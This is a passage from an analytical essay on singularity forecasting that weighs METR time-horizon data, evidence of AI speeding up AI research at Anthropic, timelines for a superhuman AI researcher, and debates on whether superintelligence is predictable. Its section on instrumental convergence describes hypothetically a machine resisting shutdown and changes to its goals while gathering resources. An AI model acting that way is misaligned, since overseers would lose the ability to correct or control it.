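Falling research productivity would change the curve in a different way. According to the essay, the standard models assume that productivity falls at the same proportional rate at every level, so the decline can slow growth but never stop it. In the table, x still grows without limit when p is 0.5, but it takes 88 years to reach a thousand, compared with ten years for the exponential.

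On the path with the bend, a forecaster who extends the first straight line will expect everything too late, and one who fits a hyperbola to the bend will predict infinite growth that never happens. Once the second line has begun, a forecaster could extend it just as Kurzweil extended the first. But its slope depends on how quickly machines can build and test their successors, and data from the human period do not include that rate.

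## Has AI progress left its trend?

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research behind their own successors, so forecasters could start checking real data for a departure from the earlier trend. AI's doubling time will stay the same if that trend holds, but will keep shrinking if AI's contribution to research feeds back strongly into further progress.

The doubling time could also fall once and then stay constant, which would make the line on a logarithmic scale steeper but still straight. The table compares the three cases. In the last, the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

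| Doubling time | Growth after 24 months | After 48 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months throughout | 11-fold | 116-fold | 380-fold |
| Four months throughout | 64-fold | 4,100-fold | 33,000-fold |
| Shrinking from seven months | 16-fold | 2,000-fold | 360,000-fold |

After two years, a steady four-month doubling time has already produced much more growth than the old seven-month trend. The shrinking doubling time has by then produced only a little more growth than the old trend, and it overtakes the steady four-month trend only in the fifth year. Evidence that AI is improving faster than it used to therefore does not by itself show that the pace will keep rising.

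### Tasks measured in human hours

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

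METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI model gets software that lets it use tools, and it attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In its simplest form the curve is

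chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20 percent of the time on tasks four times as long.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take six and a half more doublings, or just under four years at the seven-month pace and a little over two years at one doubling every four months.

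When METR (2026) revised and enlarged its set of tasks in January, the doubling time for the whole period was still about 197 days, but from 2023 on it was 131 days. The old tasks had given 165 days for those later years, with a confidence interval of 129 to 211, so a good part of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the doubling time on the earlier chart was four months, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially on the new chart, which includes much longer and more open-ended tasks.

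These figures look more like a steeper straight line than runaway growth. METR also compared different curves and found that an exponential fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But that comparison included no models released after March 2025, and AI could not have contributed much to AI research during most of the period it covers. It therefore could not have detected the feedback that the intelligence explosion school expects.

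### Why recent doublings are hard to see

Forecasters need to know how long the latest doublings took to tell whether the doubling time is shrinking, but the latest doublings are the hardest to measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original measurements took people eight hours or less. METR warns that even with the tasks it added in January, measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

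Cotra (2026) gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about 12, which implies a doubling time of two months. But the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if the figure for Opus 4.5 were exact, the doubling time could be anywhere from three weeks to two and a half years.

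Over longer periods the same uncertainty matters much less. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, gives GPT-4 a horizon of four minutes. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 35 months before Opus 4.6. An increase from four minutes to 12 hours in that time means a doubling every 4.7 months. The doubling time is 5.5 months at the low end of the confidence interval and 3.5 months at the high end.

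*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including those for tasks that no human tester had completed. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers. Those tasks would then look too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

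Measuring AI progress by task length can also make it harder to tell whether the trend has changed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that doubling a task's length changes its difficulty for AI by a different amount between two and 30 minutes than it does elsewhere. Steady improvement could therefore look like a speed-up or a slowdown as models pass through that range.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a computer can score the results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their companies. One extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success for 1 September 2026. OpenAI's own estimate is about 12 minutes and Google's is about nine, so the extrapolation is 133 times the first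 and 177 times the second.

The horizon on real work can be lower and still grow at the same rate. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would follow the same curve 28 months later. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the four-month doubling time holds only for tidy tasks. June to October is a short period to judge by, though, and an 80 percent horizon depends heavily on how many of the tasks are possible. If more than a fifth of them were impossible, even a perfect model would fall short of 80 percent.

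Other tests also show a gap between well-defined tasks and real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. AI research requires judging which experiments are worth doing, so weakness in this area could limit the feedback loop even while the models' coding improves rapidly.

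### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

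The public part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure is 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

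Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the higher estimate but notes that outsiders could easily have missed the change. Someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. This estimate is the part that matters most for the feedback loop and the hardest for outsiders to check. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

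A small experiment avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This shows that a newer model can speed up some AI research a great deal, but the study was a pilot with a single, easily scored task. It also compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

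### From a tenfold uplift to a doubled pace

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect. In informal reports cited in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), they say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Such reports are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it criticized the sample size and framing of a staff survey and said that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

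Still, a twelvefold uplift for researchers is compatible with progress that is only twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, explains why:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better algorithms. If each had contributed half of the growth and computing power grew no faster than before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.
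2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of research rises with the square root of each. Tripling it through labour alone then takes nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Cotra estimates a labour uplift of around ten, though she says it could be substantially more or less. She compares it to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

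Not every reported productivity gain is of this kind. Kwa, who co-wrote the time-horizon paper, points out that work other than coding can be a strict bottleneck. Hanson made a similar argument about engineers and their computers.

Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound very quickly, because better models would raise the uplift further. But her second and third steps show how much of a gain in labour can fail to turn into better models.

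### Other reasons for a steeper line

AI companies also changed their spending and training methods, and either change could speed up progress without any feedback from AI research. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, which makes models better.

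Neither of the main companies needs to have sped up to produce that apparent runaway growth. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased, as in Hanson's sum of exponential modes. If both kept growing at those rates, the total's growth rate would level off at Anthropic's.

Companies also changed how they train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, and it works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. If a company raises reinforcement learning's share of its training computation from 1 percent to 50 percent, the method gets 50 times as much computing power within the same budget, but the company can make this change only once. If this one-time change produces a few years of rapid progress, a forecaster could mistake it for a new trend. According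 to Bot Mutiny, METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's new findings strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

The second conclusion depends on the returns to software research. Suppose that AI does all the research, that computing power stays fixed, and that software twice as good gets twice as much research done per month. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. The feedback exponent is then

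p = 2 − 1/r

If r is 1, growth is exponential. Each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and 19 percent more if r is 0.8, so a fairly small difference in r separates an explosion from a slowdown. The recent data do not measure r directly, because computing power grew at the same time and people still did part of the work.

Davidson instead divides the loop into three stages and considers how METR's findings affect his view of each. In the first, better models supply more research labour, an effect he now thinks is much stronger than he used to believe. In the second, more labour produces more research. A twofold acceleration rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, but the shortage could still start to matter later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models, so researchers could not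 find them without more computing power for training. In the third, more research produces better models, and progress from reinforcement learning suggests that this effect is somewhat stronger than he had thought.

A sceptic who attributes more of the recent acceleration to better training methods must accept a correspondingly stronger third stage. So the sceptic has to raise the estimate for some part of the loop, whatever caused the acceleration. Davidson still considers an explosion far from inevitable, mainly because of computing power.

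The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, combines extrapolation with such a loop in its AI Futures Model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's findings to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November.

The group then used several methods to predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

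| Method | Includes further speed-up from AI research? | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating AI's research taste (its judgment about which ideas to pursue) | No | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much of its research Anthropic has automated | No | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the uplift that staff report | No | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | Yes | February 2027 |

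The self-improvement loop brings the date forward by five to about 16 months, so people who extend current trends and people who model self-improvement mostly expect the same event within about a year of each other. They disagree much more about what happens afterward, because extending trends cannot show how an AI researcher would change the pace of AI research.

The February date is also the least secure. The forecasters kept only the simulations that matched a result that was very unlikely under their model. If the model failed to predict the acceleration because part of the model is wrong, the remaining simulations have the same fault. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They also found that the date moves later if the simulations must match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 as well, because the simulations that meet both conditions accelerate less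 steeply. Their own overall forecast is that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

The break from trend seems much clearer in mathematics. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) reports that people or AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics in the six months to December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four. On 20 November an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models.

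Steady progress can produce a jump like this. Suppose the difficulty of 100 open problems follows a bell curve, and AI moves up the difficulty scale by one standard deviation every six months. As it approaches the middle of the curve, it solves two problems in one half-year, 14 in the next and 34 in the one after that. The rate of solutions rises 17-fold in a year, although the AI improves at a steady pace. It solves another 34 in the following half-year, and then the number falls because few problems are left.

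A count of the open problems AI has solved also leaves out everything that people had already solved. A system could advance from unreliable arithmetic to the level of a good professor without adding a problem to the count. Djbinder notes that AI systems made much of that progress before the count started to rise. A few years ago they could not consistently multiply numbers, and in mid-2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

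A company also decides when to apply its systems to a field. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) describes how OpenAI published 372 results in a single day in October 2026. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, and 63 percent of the published results were full solutions. Each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. Even if the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole effort cost at most about $4 million, so a company could easily attempt thousands of problems at once.

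The mathematics count is therefore good evidence of how capable AI has become but poor evidence that the doubling time is shrinking. It shows that people who watch only results can see a sudden break where the underlying curve has none. It also provides little evidence about the strength of the loop, because proving an old conjecture doesn't usually help anyone build a better AI model. But if AI research has its own thresholds, such as the point at which models can choose good experiments without human help, a smooth rise in ability could suddenly speed up research.

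### Fourteen days between generations

The loop's speed also depends on what companies choose to do. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

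The delay in training may have little effect by itself, since smaller-scale research continues. In a December reply to Amodei, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The 14-day wait may matter more because it applies to every generation. If each model takes four months to help build its successor, the wait makes the cycle only about 11 percent longer. If AI cut the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would double it. For a company that followed the rule, the wait, like other fixed delays, would eventually stop the doubling time from shrinking, unless each generation brought a larger improvement than the last. However, the rule does not bind Anthropic's competitors.

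## What can be predicted about a smarter mind

A company that waits longer between models has more time to study each one before it helps build the next, but the wait is useful only if people can learn something about a mind smarter than their own. If the event horizon school's strong claim is true, nothing they learn will help them foresee what such a mind does to the world. That claim rests on the Deep Blue argument in the 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The argument depends on an unstated assumption that people who cannot know what a mind will do cannot predict anything that depends on its actions. Chess gives the best reason to reject that assumption.

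### Moves and outcomes

Chess players' Elo ratings exist to predict results. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 100/101, or about 0.99.

Suppose a club player rated 1,900 plays Deep Blue, which was rated around 2,700. Even if she had a 50 percent chance of guessing each of its moves, her chance of guessing all of them in a forty-move game would be about one in a trillion. But she knows before the game starts that she will almost certainly lose. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could make the same forecast from the two ratings.

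Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that as people become more confident of a chess program's strength, they become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move. So the chess premise of the Deep Blue argument can be true while its conclusion is false.

But ratings depend on a long record of earlier games, and the first superhuman mind will have no record of achieving its goals in the world. A forecaster would need another reason to expect it to succeed, and would also need to know what those goals are.

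### The drive to the airport

Yudkowsky set out the Deep Blue argument on the event horizon school's behalf, then answered it a year later in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines Garry Kasparov, recently retired as the world's top player, facing an ordinary grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their styles apart. To guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. He still expects Kasparov to win. His belief that Kasparov is the better player does not help him predict any single move, but a loss would count against it.

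In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot tell which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different part of town. A commenter on the post compares this to a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the temperature of the room next week, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

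Yudkowsky argues that forecasts of a player's moves need not contain a forecast of the result, using an example that also appears in *Vingean uncertainty* with Deep Blue in Kasparov's place. He writes down, for every position, how likely he thinks each of Kasparov's possible moves is, and a computer then picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. He now has the same expectations for each move whether he faces Kasparov or the computer, but he would lose to Kasparov and easily beat the computer. If the computer has a 5 percent chance of a terrible blunder on each turn, it has only a 13 percent chance of getting through forty moves without one. The computer's surprising moves are mostly mistakes, unlike Kasparov's, which are mostly good moves that Yudkowsky had failed to understand.

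Unlike the other opponent, Kasparov chooses his moves in order to win. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he can predict the result only because he knows Kasparov's goal. In the airport example, he needs to know that his friend wants the passenger to catch the flight, plans well enough to manage it, and knows the city. The rules of chess set Kasparov's goal in advance, but nothing comparable sets the goals of a superhuman AI. People were already arguing about this ten years before Yudkowsky's post.

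### Fog instead of a wall

In July 1998, on the Extropians' mailing list, Dan Clemmensen maintained that nobody could assign a probability to any physically possible action of a superintelligence. Hanson asked whether he meant only that he had not yet thought of a way to do it. Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, Hanson said, but other people could. Clemmensen answered that for black holes he could consult the literature or an expert. Hanson then offered his own paper, which derived predictions about life after the singularity from first principles. Clemmensen called it well reasoned, but said that it began with "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would be built and what would motivate it.

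Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's concept that September, which covered the same ground more thoroughly. Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson thought the comparison misleading, because minds do not form a single ranking in which each is incomprehensible to those below it. A goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot understand anything in the abstract. Hanson thought humans had already crossed a threshold by having a general language that can describe almost anything. New kinds of minds might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to people. He gave the example of quantum computers, which researchers had learned a great deal about in a few years. He also argued that the limits of one person's brain are not the limits of humanity, since groups already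 run systems that no member fully understands. He thought our view of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual," rather than stopping at a wall.

Damien Sullivan, another participant, thought the gap between humans and superhumans would resemble the gap between a computer with four kilobytes of memory and one with sixteen megabytes. Two computers differ only in what they can do in a given time and space, not in kind, as a computer and a wristwatch do. This supports Hanson up to a point. But a person would take far too long to follow Deep Blue's program by hand, and a forecaster has to finish before the event, so being able to understand an explanation in principle doesn't help.

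The programmer Hal Finney accepted the comparison with lower animals but drew a different conclusion. Insects may understand nothing, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that works fairly well on people. Butterflies flee from large animals, including humans, and fleas and cockroaches thrive around people. People might likewise predict the aspects of posthuman behaviour that are simple enough for them to grasp, though they would miss others, just as a butterfly cannot foresee an insecticide.

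Bostrom thought some forecasts about the world after the singularity were fairly safe. A superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and if several independent powers were competing, economic theory should predict some of their behaviour. He argued that if nobody could know anything about that world, people would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they could not anticipate the effects of anything they did.

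Bostrom's main idea was to predict the future from values. He reasoned that superintelligent machines would have technology powerful enough to make the world look the way they wanted, and that the people who built them should be able to influence what they wanted. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, and work out what the world would look like if each of them prevailed. He called these possible futures tracks, because events that started down one would follow it to the end. He did not expect a machine to rebel just because it was intelligent. He thought a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches was implausible only because nobody would have a reason to build one.

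He saw two limits to this method. It might be very hard to calculate which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, for instance, and people might have no idea what living in that arrangement would be like. In that second sense, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but people could still predict much of what posthumans do. The weakest part of his argument is probably its assumption that the builders make no serious mistake about the machine's values.

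The physicist Michael Nielsen wanted to know what "unpredictable" meant. Before the American presidential election of 1996 nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the polls thought it very likely. To predict something, in this sense, is to consider some futures more probable than others, and a forecaster can make a start by ruling futures out. Nielsen gave several examples of limits that would bind even an AI that dominated the planet:

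- If special relativity is right, a signal that travelled faster than light could also carry messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no such signal is possible.
- In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. They used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s.
- Computer scientists have proved that ordinary computers cannot efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which is to work out the output of a circuit so large that one has only a compressed description of it.

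The second example is the most encouraging, because it shows that people can discover new limits on future technology by thinking harder about theories they already have. Physical theories can turn out to be wrong, and Vinge warned another participant that some apparently immutable barriers may be misconceptions. Theorems are safer, but each rules out only the specific thing it covers, so an AI that could not solve one problem might get what it wanted by solving an easier one. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political or economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast in a world run by humans.

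Chislenko objected to speaking of a single horizon. Every prediction has an observer, and he preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it shows that different people reach the limit at different points. He thought most people had already reached it. They had no working model of the civilization they lived in, and a future full of ever smarter people and machines would confuse them about as much as the present did. Research organisations, though, might build increasingly accurate models of the whole system and understand it better than anyone before them. On this view, a horizon depends on what somebody knows, and it can move away as one approaches it. The strong claim is about people in general, so it holds only if there is a horizon that no group of humans could push back, whatever tools they used.

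Yudkowsky, still a teenager, took the other side. Asked what life would be like after the singularity, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He argued that people who imagine the future change one thing and tacitly assume the rest will stay the same. But the rest has causes, such as evolution and the conflicts between mortal creatures with limited resources, and superintelligence could remove them. He therefore allowed only arguments that one could program into an AI with no human assumptions. This demanding test rules out careless predictions but not all predictions, and he went on to make several himself, including that human bodies and society would "evaporate".

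### Vinge's answer

Vinge had expected most critics to dispute whether machines could reach human intelligence at all, which was the usual objection. This time, he noted, they most often disputed his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He stood by the milder claim that later progress would be "qualitatively less understandable", and admitted that several of his reasons for suspecting something stronger depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, particularly on comparisons with distributed computing systems. The strong claim is hard to defend this way, because anyone who uses such assumptions to show that superhumans are unknowable is claiming to know something about them.

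He also described a superhuman who would be fairly easy to imagine. The conscious part of a human mind is probably a small part of what goes on in it, and the conscious part of a superhuman's mind might be no larger. Such a superhuman would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vast numbers of lesser processes would unconsciously sift information, and a conscious part of roughly human depth would make decisions based on the results. People could then understand its purposes reasonably well but not follow how it arrived at its plans. This is close to the position Yudkowsky later took about Kasparov.

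Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" stopped intelligent people from thinking about what would happen past a certain date, and that many of Vinge's fans scolded anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge did not quite do so, but said that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if the transition was slow, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

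On 7 September Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Hanson thought nearly everyone would agree that the world may be hard to imagine after another billion years of progress. He found Vinge's view radical because Vinge thought this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI, so he wanted to discuss timing instead. Nine days later Vinge replied that his two basic points left the form of the posthuman world completely open. He also ranked the possibilities by how likely he thought they were, with a very fast transition first and no singularity at all second. Hanson gave up, because he had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept in mind and now thought that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that superhumans would bring big changes.

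The exchange did not settle how far to weaken the strong claim. "Qualitatively less understandable" is compatible with Hanson's fog, and neither man proposed a way to measure how thick the fog would be.

### Predictions that need few facts about goals

Clemmensen's objection still applies to Bostrom's tracks and Yudkowsky's airport, because both depend on knowing what the mind wants. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered a partial answer, arguing that AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives. Bostrom later developed this idea under the name instrumental convergence.

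Some things are useful for almost any goal. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems, cure diseases or make park benches will usually achieve less if somebody switches it off, and more if it has more energy, materials and computing power. If somebody changes its goals, it will stop pursuing its present ones, so it has a reason to prevent that too. A forecaster who doesn't know a machine's goal can therefore still expect it to protect itself, gather resources and resist changes to its goals.

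*Vingean uncertainty* uses the same idea in reverse. If explorers found a huge alien machine, they could recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry power. They could infer that intelligent beings had built the machine for some purpose, even without knowing what it was.

The argument assumes that the machine pursues goals consistently and that more resources would help it achieve them. A system whose only goal is to finish one small task and then stop would have little use for a second power station. The prediction is also limited. A superintelligence would probably collect matter and energy, but we can't infer from the argument what it would do with them.

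How much this matters depends on how sensitive the outcome is to the goal. Suppose that a machine can turn each tonne of matter into one of two products, and that it values the first at 51 and the second at 49. It will make only the first, but if the values were swapped, it would make only the second. A forecaster who knows both values to within 5 percent can predict that the machine will use all the matter it can get, but cannot tell which product it will make. Bostrom's tracks have the same difficulty. Knowing roughly what the builders value narrows the list of tracks, but two that begin close together may end far apart.

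Defenders of the horizon can add that small differences also grow in the ordinary world. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, an error of 0.1% grows to about 100% in 20 days. Measuring the weather a thousand times more accurately would let the forecaster see only another 20 days ahead. A world that changes very fast would presumably have many processes like this.

But a capable mind counteracts such growth wherever it cares about the result. If a road is closed, the friend takes another one, and the passenger still catches his flight. Small disturbances hardly affect the arrival, but they do affect everything the driver doesn't care about, such as the route and which shops the car passes. A superintelligence might therefore make the things it wants more predictable and everything else less so. That gives people reason to worry about whether they will have a place in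 its world, because their fate could be a side effect of plans made for other purposes.

### What the formal results prove

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has turned the Deep Blue argument into a general proof. A person who could accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can predict all its decisions. The proof applies to any design, even if the person knows the machine's goals.

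Yampolskiy's proof concerns predicting every decision exactly. A person who foresaw 99 decisions in a hundred would not contradict it, because the machine's advantage could lie in the remaining one. Yampolskiy allows that people may learn to predict an overall outcome with some statistical certainty, though not all the steps towards it. His proof therefore supports the first half of the Deep Blue argument but leaves the step from actions to consequences as weak as before. The LessWrong wiki's *event horizon thesis* likewise says that the informal version "does not rule out all predictions".

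The proof also has exceptions in simple settings. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that in noughts and crosses even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the game, because people have already found the best moves. The more a setting resembles this game, the less a smarter mind can surprise anyone. The limit on prediction is therefore probably weaker where people control what a machine can do, although the real world allows far more moves than noughts and crosses.

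Other formal limits have little to do with intelligence. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. This holds for unintelligent programs as well as intelligent ones, and it would apply even to a superintelligence trying to predict very small programs. It is still possible to prove exactly what many individual programs do, and engineers rely on this when they choose a program simple enough to check.

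A self-improving AI, like its human makers, would have to approve the design of a more intelligent successor without knowing exactly what that successor would do. Deep Blue's programmers managed this on a small scale. They could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched for them and so had good reason to believe that it would try to win. If nobody could predict anything about a smarter mind, then every machine in an intelligence explosion would create the next one with no idea of what it would do.

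### Evidence from existing systems

Chess has provided a direct test of Hanson's belief that people can learn the concepts of a stronger mind. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found patterns in its games that do not occur in human ones, then searched its internal workings for the concepts it was using. The paper kept only concepts that were new to human chess and could be taught to another AI. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four did better afterwards.

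The grandmasters improved after seeing examples, which goldfish would not, so the result counts in Hanson's favour. However, the study was small and its method favoured success. The grandmasters saw only concepts that the researchers could isolate and teach to a machine, and a defender of the horizon would expect the excluded concepts to be the ones beyond people. The search also covered only concepts with a simple mathematical form. On the other hand, the grandmasters had a fixed amount of time and might have learned more with longer.

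The grandmasters learned these concepts only after AlphaZero had used them, and predicting what a system will do is harder. The batch of open problems that OpenAI gave its model, which Leech and colleagues describe, is a better guide to that. Nobody could have written out the solutions beforehand, but mathematicians knew exactly what a solution had to establish, as in the airport case but with an unusually clear destination. That knowledge did not tell anyone which problems the model would solve, and OpenAI published only 372 results from about 4,000 problems. To predict that a system will solve a problem, a forecaster also needs to know that it is capable enough.

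AI systems, however, have often surprised people without being superior to them. An AI that is less competent than people overall can still be unpredictable if it looks for solutions where people would not, and Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI programs can be read this way. A defender of the event horizon can fairly say that people who fail to foresee what weaker systems do will hardly do better with stronger ones. But Vinge placed the horizon at the arrival of the first superhuman mind. If unfamiliar methods and unknown goals limit prediction as much as superior intelligence does, prediction can fail well before then, and people could improve it by studying how a system works and what its goals are, even if they never learned to think as well as it does.

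## Which combinations of claims are consistent

All three strong claims concern the arrival of the first mind smarter than any person. Believers in accelerating change try to predict when it will arrive, believers in the event horizon think no one can predict what happens afterward, and believers in the intelligence explosion expect intelligence to increase rapidly from that point. Whether two of the claims contradict each other depends mainly on which later developments each one covers.

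### The curve and the explosion

The strong claim of accelerating change is that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so the arrival of new technologies can be predicted fairly precisely. The strong claim of the intelligence explosion is that each improvement in intelligence leads to further improvements at the speed of transistors, rapidly producing superintelligence.

These statements do not contradict each other as they stand. Self-improvement can follow a smooth curve, as the growth equation shows, and "typically exponential" allows other shapes. They contradict each other only if someone adds, as Yudkowsky's forecaster of 2099 does, that today's doubling time will stay the same after machines take over the research.

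The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to end the accelerating change school's curve when smarter-than-human AI arrives. This takes little away from the school's claims, since the only threshold Yudkowsky names in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay is the creation of AI.

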